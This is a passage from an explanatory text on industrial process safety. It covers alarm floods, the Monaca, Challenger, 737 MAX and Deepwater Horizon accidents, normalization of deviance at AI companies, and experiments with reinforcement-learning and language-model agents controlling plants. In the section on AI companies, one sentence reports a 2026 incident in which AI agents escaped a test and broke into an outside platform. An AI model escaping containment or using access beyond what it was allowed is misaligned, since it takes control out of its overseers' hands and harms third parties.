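Software can remove many of the remaining alarms. When a temperature hovers around its limit, the alarm may sound dozens of times. Engineers can prevent this by letting the alarm reset only when the temperature has fallen a few degrees. They can also group the alarms caused by one event, so that an operator who loses a pump sees one message about the pump instead of separate messages about flow, pressure and temperature. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a set time.

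Each of these methods can also hide information from operators. A shelved alarm is an impaired barrier, so it belongs in the same register as a broken valve, with a date for returning it to service. Grouping alarms can hide a second fault that resembles a consequence of the first. The Energy Institute acknowledges that companies struggle to remove alarms without leaving operators less aware of the plant's condition.

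Alarm floods also affect layer of protection analysis. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, analysts can credit an ordinary alarm and the operator's response with reducing a risk by a factor of up to 10. That may be reasonable for an alarm that sounds alone. But if the event that triggers it also triggers 200 others, the operator may miss it, and analysts should give it little or no credit.

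Alarm floods remain a problem despite the guidance on managing them. In September 2022 a vessel overfilled at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and the escaping naphtha, a flammable liquid, caught fire and killed two workers. Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024) reports that the investigators again called for better ways to manage abnormal situations, including alarm floods.

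### Three valves on one screen at Monaca

At Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, workers gave commands through a badly designed display. The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene, then cools the hot, flammable gas in a quench tower. To clean carbon out of Furnace 5, Shell isolated it from the tower by closing two motor-operated valves in a row between them.

On June 4, 2025, a process control engineer was bringing Furnace 5 back into service, a task the engineer had never done before. The engineer opened a valve by mistake, which left two valves open at once. Four other furnaces were producing gas, and some of it flowed backwards from the tower into Furnace 5, where pilot flames were burning. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (Hale, 2026) reports that the furnace exploded six minutes after the command to open the valve. Fifteen employees evacuated and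 nobody died or was seriously injured, according to Chemical Processing, but the damage was estimated at $95 million.

The screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit. It had no clear labels and did not ask the engineer to confirm the command.

Shell had identified the backflow in its hazard analyses as a potentially fatal explosion hazard. The 11 controls it relied on to prevent the backflow were all administrative. They depended on people knowing and following the company's rules, so a newcomer to the task could easily miss several at once.

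The company that licensed the furnace design had supplied an engineered control, a control panel that could prevent backflow, but Shell had not set it up for reopening a furnace isolated by two valves. In its final report, released on September 16, 2026, the Board recommended an engineered control that works in every mode of operation (CSB, *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire*, 2026). It also asked Shell to look for other dangerous scenarios in the unit that only administrative controls address.

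Better labels would have made the mistake less likely. A confirmation box with the text "Are you sure?" might not have helped, because someone who has picked the wrong valve is usually sure. A more useful message would give the consequence, for example that this is the last closed valve between flammable gas and a lit flame. An interlock that kept the second valve closed would have worked even if the engineer had ignored the message.

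### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automating as much as possible in response to Texas City and Monaca could make the remaining human work harder, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But they cannot automate the parts they don't know how to specify, so they leave those to the operator. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. It tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the person taking over needs more skill than someone who ran the plant by hand every day.

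That skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator may have become clumsy at controlling the process after years of monitoring a controller. Bainbridge was at least as concerned about thinking skills, because people learn how a plant responds by acting on it and seeing the result. She pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

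An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge described operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic controller in an emergency has no time for this.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The usual solution is to add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. If a company uses a computer because it can consider more information faster than a person can, an operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

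She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. At Texas City, BP instead halved the training department's budget between 1998 and 2004 and did not buy simulators for the unit, although its own investigators had recommended them.

### Experiments on people who supervise automation

Bainbridge's paper presented an argument without experiments. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument by giving people automation that works for a while and then fails.

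In one of the best-known studies, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied every ten minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the faults the system missed. This suggests that inattention comes partly from having other tasks, which a manager can change. It also suggests that Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching does not always apply, though these people knew that faults would occur.

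In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task and gave half of them a computer that flagged events needing a response. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer recommended something wrong, about 65% of responses followed it, although the students had learned that the other instruments were always right.

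Despite these results, people may still do better with the computer than without it. Suppose it catches 99% of 10,000 events and people always respond to the ones it catches. At the students' error rates, people would miss 300 events without the computer and 41 with it (41% of the 100 it overlooked). But a designer who assumed that the person and the computer fail independently would expect only three misses (3% of 100), and would underestimate the failures by a factor of about 14.

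The evidence that skill decays is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. This supports Bainbridge's concern about thinking skills more than her concern about manual ones, though the sample was small.

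A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and somewhat reduced workload, but it also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing or carrying out the action.

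The meta-analysis gives stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The 18 experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers combined the direction and statistical significance of the effects. Their result can't be used to estimate how many more accidents to expect. Many participants in this field are students with a few hours' training, and they usually face a failure within an hour or two, while a plant operator may wait years for one. A longer wait probably makes people less alert, but professional training and better displays should help. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. The laboratory result is therefore a good reason to test a particular design, but it does not necessarily apply to every control room.

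### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know what automation they were supervising, though Bainbridge had assumed that operators know at least this much. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing first meant MCAS only for rare, steep climbs, then gave it more authority during development. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals it gave pilots, so they did not know how far it could move the tail or that one faulty sensor could trigger it.

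On October 29, 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not keep up. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, but they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Unlike the crew of Flight 610, they had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch and think.

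Boeing maintained that pilots already had a procedure for a tail motor that runs when it shouldn't. It had assumed that they would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds. In the accidents, a false reading set off other warnings at the same time, and MCAS kept stopping and restarting, which made the problem harder to recognize.

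After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about the danger and repeated the procedure. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed part of it and switched off the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast by then that the force of the air kept them from turning the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The pilots needed to know about the fault, but by the time they switched off the motor, they had no reliable way to correct it.

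### Whether a person can really supervise

Companies often list a human supervisor as a safeguard without checking whether anyone could do the job. The supervisor needs all five things in this table, because being strong in four does not make up for lacking the fifth.

| What the supervisor needs | How to test it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long ordinary operators take to respond to an unexpected fault, and compare that with the time before harm becomes unavoidable | Boeing assumed about four seconds; its test pilot took over ten |
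| Information | Make one instrument read falsely in a simulator and see whether operators can tell from the others | At Texas City the flows in and out were on separate screens |
| Skill | Check when the person last did this task, including the abnormal version | The engineer at Monaca had never done it |
| Authority | Check that the person can stop the process without asking permission, and that the automation will not undo the command | MCAS repeatedly reversed the pilots' corrections |
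| A safe action | Try the planned response at several stages of the emergency, including late ones | At Texas City, opening the outlet late heated the feed and helped the tower overflow |

Surprise drills can test all five together, but ten successes in ten drills are weak evidence that an operator is reliable. An operator who fails 10% of the time, the rate many companies assume for responding to an alarm, would still pass all ten about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. Even that result overstates reliability if the operators suspect that a drill is coming.

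The time test can rule out some arrangements with simple arithmetic. If one person has to approve 200 commands an hour from an AI agent, they have 18 seconds for each, including the time to find out what the command would do. The company can slow the agent down or require approval only for commands that could cause serious harm. If neither leaves enough time, it should stop counting the person as a barrier and install a barrier that works without them.

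## Recognizing warning signs and deciding to stop

Many serious accidents follow warnings that people noticed, wrote down and accepted. The best-studied case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. For more than four years, engineers had been finding damage to the kind of seal that failed that day.

### The seals on the space shuttle

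Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986).

In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had calculated that it would close. A NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not think the result mattered much, and the design stayed the same.

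| Flight | What engineers found afterward | Why the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Nobody raised it at the senior review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot had blown past the first ring in several joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but [...] acceptable" |
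| April 1985 | One ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the ring behind it was eroded too | Engineers blamed a leak test at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure |

The 1984 argument left a margin of only about 5%, and the damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Both NASA and Thiokol also knew that raising the test pressure made the air blow holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage at the joints between segments, but more than half of flights did after NASA raised the test pressure there in 1984.

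In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint that was supposed to hold up flights until someone dealt with the O-ring problem. He then waived it six times in a row. That December the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell recommended closing the problem, although nobody had fixed it, to his project director, who passed the request on to NASA. Asked why, Russell testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later said was a mistake.

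The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. The night before, managers looked only at the flights with damaged seals, which had launched at 53 to 75 °F, and saw no pattern. Across all earlier flights, damage occurred on three of the 20 at 66 °F or above and on all four at 63 °F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. In Thiokol's own tests, a compressed seal at 50 °F had not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes. The joints were at about 31 °F when Challenger launched.

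The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53 °F. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion.

### How damage became evidence of safety

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. At first the standard was that gas should not touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Once engineers had explained the first damage and the shuttle had come home safely, they began to compare new damage with the damage they had already accepted.

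This can move a limit a long way in steps that each look small. If managers accept 5% more damage than the last time, ten times in a row, they end up accepting 63% more than when they started.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings looked less serious at the time than they do now. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Unusual damage, such as that after the cold launch, seemed unlikely to recur. Frequent damage came to look like normal behavior for the joint.

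Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a disaster, but that record was weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 flights would avoid one about 38% of the time.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as replying that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineering analysis and the safe returns had convinced people that flying was safe. Feynman seems right about the logic, and Vaughan about what most managers believed. NASA did ground the shuttle for problems it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, which fits her account. But some engineers never accepted the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his management in writing that a joint failure could cause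 "loss of human life".

The disagreement affects the remedy, because replacing the managers might have been enough if they had knowingly gambled. NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible and created a new safety office. But safety staff at its centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check, and later budget cuts reduced their numbers. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had been breaking off fuel tanks for years, and some of it had damaged Columbia's wing. Before the accident, NASA had given shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a space station deadline, according to Dulac and colleagues.

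### Drift toward the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) offers a more general account of why organizations move toward danger. He pictures people at work as moving within a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company loses too much money, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the operation is no longer safe.

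People constantly vary how they work, partly because conditions change and partly because they look for easier ways to do the job. Managers press them to keep costs down, and tiredness and inconvenience lead them to reduce their effort. Both pressures tend to move them toward the safety limit. They can see cost and effort every day, but they may not see the safety limit until someone crosses it.

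Extra barriers can make the limit harder to see. A crew that disables one to save time sees no harm, but as with postponed repairs, the danger depends on what other people have done to the other barriers. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. Different departments had decided on passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and crew working patterns. Each was trying to run its own part efficiently, and none could easily see the combined effect.

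Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns or wider safety margins would keep people away from the limit of safe operation for long. Campaigns work only while they continue, and people may adapt to a wider margin until it disappears, for example by driving faster in cars with better brakes. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practice recovering near it.

The model explains why a plant can get more dangerous without anyone deciding to take a risk. It does not show how fast the plant is drifting or how close it is to the limit, so managers need to measure both.

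### Which measurements warn of a major release

Useful warning measurements track the sequence of events that leads to a major release. For example, US refiners' indicator standard has two public tiers that count larger and smaller releases, and two internal tiers that cover demands on safety systems and how well the site keeps up with its safety work.

| Measurement | Why it can warn of a major release | How it can mislead |
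|---|---|---|
| Small leaks and fires | Material has already escaped, and a larger hole or a nearby flame might have made it a disaster | The count falls if people stop reporting |
| Demands on trips and relief valves | A disturbance has got past the normal controls | Operators may bypass a trip to avoid triggering it |
| Overdue tests and repairs | Hidden failures are probably building up | Managers can postpone the due dates |
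| Personal injuries | They mostly do not, because slips and falls have different causes | A good rate can reassure people about the wrong hazard |

Small leaks happen often enough that a change in their rate can be detected. If a refinery normally has about 20 a year, chance alone would produce 35 or more in fewer than 1 year in 500.

A demand on a safety system can show that the plant's risk calculation is wrong. In the earlier layer of protection analysis, the reactor lost cooling once in ten years and the operator dealt with nine out of ten of those failures, so the safety instrumented system should have to act about once a century. If it stops the reaction three times in one year, the risk may be much higher than calculated, even if the manager is pleased that the system works. At three demands a year, even with a 99% reliable trip and a 99% reliable relief valve, the expected frequency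 of a burst reactor is 3 in 10,000 a year, which is 30 times the target.

The independent panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after the Texas City explosion found that the company had measured process safety mainly by personal injury rates, and had taken improving rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The eight earlier releases from the stack at Texas City would have been a better guide.

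No indicator can show exactly when an accident will happen, and major accidents are too rare for most companies to check how well their indicators predict them. Leak counts can also mislead. When a company starts encouraging people to report leaks, the count should go up even if the plant is no worse. A manager who rewards staff for a low count will probably get fewer reports.

### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

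Sometimes the warning is a single test result. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to leave a well in the Gulf of Mexico and needed to know whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out.

The crew replaced some of the drilling mud with lighter seawater to reduce the weight on the cement, then released the pressure in the drill pipe. If the cement was sound, the pressure should have stayed at zero. Instead it kept returning, and finally reached about 1,400 pounds per square inch.

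One of the drilling crew had an explanation he called the bladder effect. He thought the heavy mud above a closed rubber seal was pressing on the fluid below it. BP's supervisors on the rig had the crew repeat the test on a second, narrower pipe. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, so they decided the cement had passed.

But both pipes led to the same space below the seal, so their pressures should have been roughly equal. The second result was no reason to dismiss the first, and the difference between them was another warning sign. The narrower pipe may have been blocked, or someone may have left a valve closed. Investigators later concluded that the bladder effect could not have produced the reading. Within two hours, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

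Repeating a test until it gives the expected answer makes the test much less reliable. If a test wrongly passes bad cement 10% of the time, a crew that makes three independent attempts and accepts any pass will approve it 27% of the time.

The presidential commission on the spill found that neither the regulator nor the companies had a written procedure for interpreting this test. The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. A failed test would have meant more delay, though nobody can show that the schedule or budget made the supervisors more willing to accept the explanation for the ambiguous reading.

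### When stopping pays

Suppose a shutdown costs $1 million and the accident it might prevent would cost $2 billion. If p is the amount by which stopping reduces the chance of the accident, stopping pays on average when

p × $2 billion > $1 million

or when p is above 0.0005. That is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A manager can therefore think an accident very unlikely and still be wrong to continue. On Deepwater Horizon, another day would have cost roughly $1 million, and the accident eventually cost BP about $65 billion. A day's delay was worth the money if it reduced the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 65,000.

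The calculation treats deaths as another expense. If the accident would also kill ten people and the company values each life at $10 million, the total loss rises to $2.1 billion and the threshold falls only slightly, from 0.050% to 0.048%. The people at risk might reasonably object that they never agreed to this trade. A company can partly answer them by setting a maximum acceptable chance of killing someone, regardless of what a shutdown costs. The threshold also depends on how much of the loss the company pays. If bankruptcy limits its share to $200 million, its neighbors bear the rest and its own threshold is 0.5%, ten times the original 0.050%.

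Stopping can be dangerous too. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a startup. If shutting down and restarting carries a 0.1% chance of the same accident, stopping is worthwhile only when continuing carries a chance above 0.15%. Running more slowly or holding the plant steady may be safer than a full shutdown.

Repeated false alarms are a harder problem. Suppose ignoring a certain warning leads to an accident 0.1% of the time, and the accident costs 2,000 times as much as a shutdown. Stopping is then worth twice what it costs, yet 999 out of 1,000 shutdowns would prove unnecessary. A manager who always stops will soon look too cautious, while one who ignores the warning 20 times has a 98% chance of avoiding an accident.

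A cheap test can reduce the cost of false alarms. If a $10,000 test clears nine out of ten of them, the average cost of responding to one falls from $1 million to about $110,000. But the test must almost never clear a real problem, and the crew has to stop if the test doesn't clear the alarm.

### Setting the limits in advance

A night-shift supervisor cannot tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.2% chance, even though the first is below the break-even point and the second is well above it. If the decision depends on a fresh estimate each time, anyone who wants to continue can usually find a reason to lower it slightly.

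Engineers can set limits in advance, when no job is waiting and they have time to calculate. For the test on Deepwater Horizon, they could have written down the largest acceptable rise in pressure and how many minutes the crew had to wait. Any larger rise would have counted as a failed test. The crew would then have kept the heavy mud in the well until an onshore engineer who was not responsible for the schedule had explained the reading and confirmed the explanation with a separate measurement.

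A rule like this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Before Challenger's launch, the engineers instead had to prove that launching would be unsafe. They had too little data from cold flights to do so, which was itself a reason to wait.

The company also needs to decide who may stop the work and who may restart it. Workers on Deepwater Horizon nominally had authority to stop an unsafe job, but that was of limited use when they thought the well had passed its test. Someone other than the person who sets a limit should have the power to waive it. Mulloy could both impose and waive a launch constraint, and senior NASA officials apparently did not know the constraint existed.

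Fixed limits have drawbacks. Dulac and colleagues note that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if operators had to resolve every uncertainty first. A company should therefore reserve mandatory stops for a short list of warnings that could precede a catastrophe. Fixed limits can also discourage thinking. Vaughan found that NASA staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. People therefore still need the freedom to stop before they reach a limit.

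Some limits will turn out to be wrong, and a company must be able to change them. It can treat this like any other change to the plant, with a review and new evidence, and compare the proposed limit with the original as well as the current one. It should avoid changing a limit while a job is on hold until the decision is made.

### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue in their September 2026 paper that AI companies are prone to normalization of deviance. They identify four mechanisms and illustrate them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX.

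The first mechanism is production pressure, which at NASA came from the launch schedule. In AI, according to the paper, it comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. The second is false assurance from past success, such as treating a model's uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing similarly argued to regulators that a related system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX.

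Vaughan calls it structural secrecy when the way an organization divides up work keeps important information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything. At NASA, an 18-page analysis of the damage after the cold launch had shrunk to one page by the time it reached the top review, and that page did not mention temperature. Barkett and colleagues think findings from AI safety teams may similarly fail to reach the people who decide on releases.

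The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and agency managers overruled their own engineers. AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

Three Mile Island fits the argument less well than Challenger. The crew had become used to high temperatures in a drain pipe, which looks like normalization. But they were following their training when they turned down the emergency pumps, so normalization doesn't explain that mistake.

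A larger problem is that all three cases ended in disaster. Suppose 90 of 100 organizations show all four mechanisms and three of those 90 have a catastrophe. Anyone who studies only the three catastrophes will find the mechanisms every time, even though the other 87 organizations had them too. They would find the same thing if only three organizations had the mechanisms and all three failed. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. To estimate how often it does, researchers would need to choose organizations before knowing the outcome and include some without the mechanisms.

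The paper is also cautious about whether drift is happening in AI companies now. It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Containment failed in that case, but a company can fail at containment without having gradually lowered its standards. Safety researchers have resigned in public protest, which is consistent with drift, though people who leave in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff.

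Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing drift from learning by examining successive versions of companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. This is a good idea but hard to carry out in a crowded market. If five companies each released a major model every three months, at evenly spaced dates, every policy revision would fall within about nine days of a release. Researchers would also need to consider what changed and the reasons given, ideally without knowing the dates.

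Some of the paper's recommendations don't require proof that drift is under way. It proposes safety teams that have the power to delay a product and sit outside the management chain under pressure to release it. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Outside evaluators would get funding from sources other than the company and access that does not depend on its cooperation. Employees could report incidents anonymously and without blame. The paper also recommends research into how models work internally and staged releases, with positive evidence of safety required at each stage.

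NASA's experience supports the emphasis on independent funding and authority, since its safety staff had neither before either shuttle accident. It also suggests that creating a new office is easier than giving it that independence. One drawback of the recommendations is that a team that can block releases may block some that would have done no harm, and nobody will find out which ones.

AI companies also have fewer established standards against which to measure deviance. NASA started with a clear expectation that gas should not touch the rings, and still drifted away from it. According to the paper, common practice in AI tends to become the standard because no older one exists. A company can partly make up for this by writing down, before it tests a model, which results would delay the release and who would have to agree to proceed. If it later releases the model despite such a result, it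 will still have a record of the original limit.

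## Letting AI systems act in hazardous plants

Companies already use AI in hazardous plants, mostly to predict faults or advise operators, and in a few cases to move valves. The harm a wrong output can do depends largely on how much authority the AI has.

| What the AI may do | What a wrong output can cause | State of use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which equipment will fail | Crews replace a sound part or miss a failing one | Routine |
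| Advise operators on settings | An operator may follow bad advice | In use at chemical plants |
| Change set points, the targets that conventional controllers work toward | The plant moves to a dangerous state while every controller works correctly | Language model agents tested in simulation; companies have announced products |
| Move valves directly | A disturbance starts at once | In use on a few units |
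| Decide when to shut down for safety | Nothing stops an emergency | US, Australian and allied agencies advise against using language models for this |

The German company Evonik Oxeno uses AI to advise operators in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its models draw on more than a million simulations that engineers ran beforehand, so operators get a recommendation within seconds when the feedstock changes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. Operators still review the recommendations, but Evonik is working on sending the recommendations straight to the control system. That change would give the same model more authority, so the change would need its own safety review.

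Some products sound more autonomous, but there is little evidence so far of their use. In June 2026 Honeywell announced "autonomous control room operations" for the petrochemical company Borouge (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). In October three technology companies announced agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" (Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*). The agents that Emerson released in December work with simulation and planning software, not plant controls (Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities*, 2026).

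### Reinforcement learning at two plants

The systems that do move valves use reinforcement learning, which trains software by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The software makes many mistakes while it learns, so engineers usually train it on a simulator. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that detailed simulators are often too complex to generate enough training data. The method has spread slowly in the process industries for other reasons too. A controller trained for one system often does not work on another, and engineers have to design the scoring carefully, according to *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026).

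ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, uses reinforcement learning to control a distillation tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a flammable gas. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the software, calls it the first formal adoption of the method for direct control of a plant. Conventional controllers could not hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes.

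Engineers trained ENEOS's reinforcement learning controller on a simulator built from plant data, and retrained it if they could not explain its behavior. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly, starting with a 35-day run in early 2022 in which operators never took manual control. A manager at ENEOS says it has run for more than four years without model-related problems (Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can switch it off.

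All of these results come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. They report that steam use fell by about 40%, but a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement shows that this refers only to the steam previously used to hold the level. Four years of operation, equivalent to about 140,000 valve adjustments at the operators' old pace, is good evidence that the controller can handle ordinary days. It is weaker evidence about rare emergencies, since a controller that caused a dangerous failure once every ten years on average would still have about a two-in-three chance of running for four years without one. Neither account reports how often the interlocks had to act, which would be more informative.

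*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reports a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several reinforcement learning agents control the removal of acid gas, which typically contains hydrogen sulfide, the gas that killed two workers at Deer Park. The companies introduced the agents in three phases and connected them through the existing control system to keep its safety functions. Initial figures show that the process used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas), but the companies were still evaluating the system at the time.

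### Language models in laboratories and simulations

Language models have controlled much smaller equipment. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had one run two heaters in a laboratory kit, and it held the temperature about as well as a conventional controller. Vyas and colleagues used language model agents to recover from faults in simulations of a mixing unit and a reactor. Other software checked each plan before it took effect, and a safety system took over if the agents found no acceptable plan in time.

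In a less encouraging experiment at the Swedish research institute RISE, AI agents monitored a simulated timber kiln while a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None identified the fault, and no alarm sounded even though the simulated wood was being damaged (Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*). The operators at Texas City had a similar problem with their level gauge, so replacing people with an agent would not necessarily solve it.

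### The OperAItor experiment

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested whether language models could keep a plant running after something broke. They simulated a reactor that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column that separates the acetone. The plant had eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps, each with a spare, and 11 automatic safety functions, six of which stopped the whole plant. The safety functions read the plant's true condition, even when a fault gave the ordinary controllers false readings.

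When monitoring software detected something abnormal, it gave a language model agent the readings, the likely causes and facts about the equipment involved. The agent could reply with up to three commands to change a set point within limits, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, or request extra venting or emergency cooling. The agent could not bypass the safety functions or change the limits that triggered them.

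Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios, of which ten had one fault, seven had two and three had three. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. In those 18, each fault lasted until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped without the agent, so the agent could not succeed just by waiting.

They compared five ways of checking the agent's commands. The "fixed rules" required the agent to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard and follow the written procedure, and rejected commands it had no authority to give. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

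| Check on the agent's commands | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the plant could accept the command | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| The same model, called again as a judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| A simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and the simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The three larger models each had seven stops without checks and five to eight with them, compared with 18 with no agent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using an agent rather than from adding checks.

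Much of the agents' success may not have required a language model. They could usually save 11 of the 18 scenarios, and in eight of those a pump had failed while a working spare stood by. Conventional logic can start a spare pump automatically, but the experiment did not test such logic for comparison. It also had no human operator, so the 18 stops occurred with nobody at the controls.

The checks made more difference to Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. It had 13 stops unchecked and 7 with the fixed rules, but 15 when it judged its own proposals. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the fixed rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the record the agent had to fill in may have guided it toward a usable command, so the improvement may not have come from rejecting bad commands.

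Some checks also seemed to help when the agent could act repeatedly. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times without checks, 11 times with the judge, and five times each with the simulation and the fixed rules. In one unchecked run, a drum that collected liquid from the top of the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's target level. The control system then drew liquid out faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began instead of about 36.

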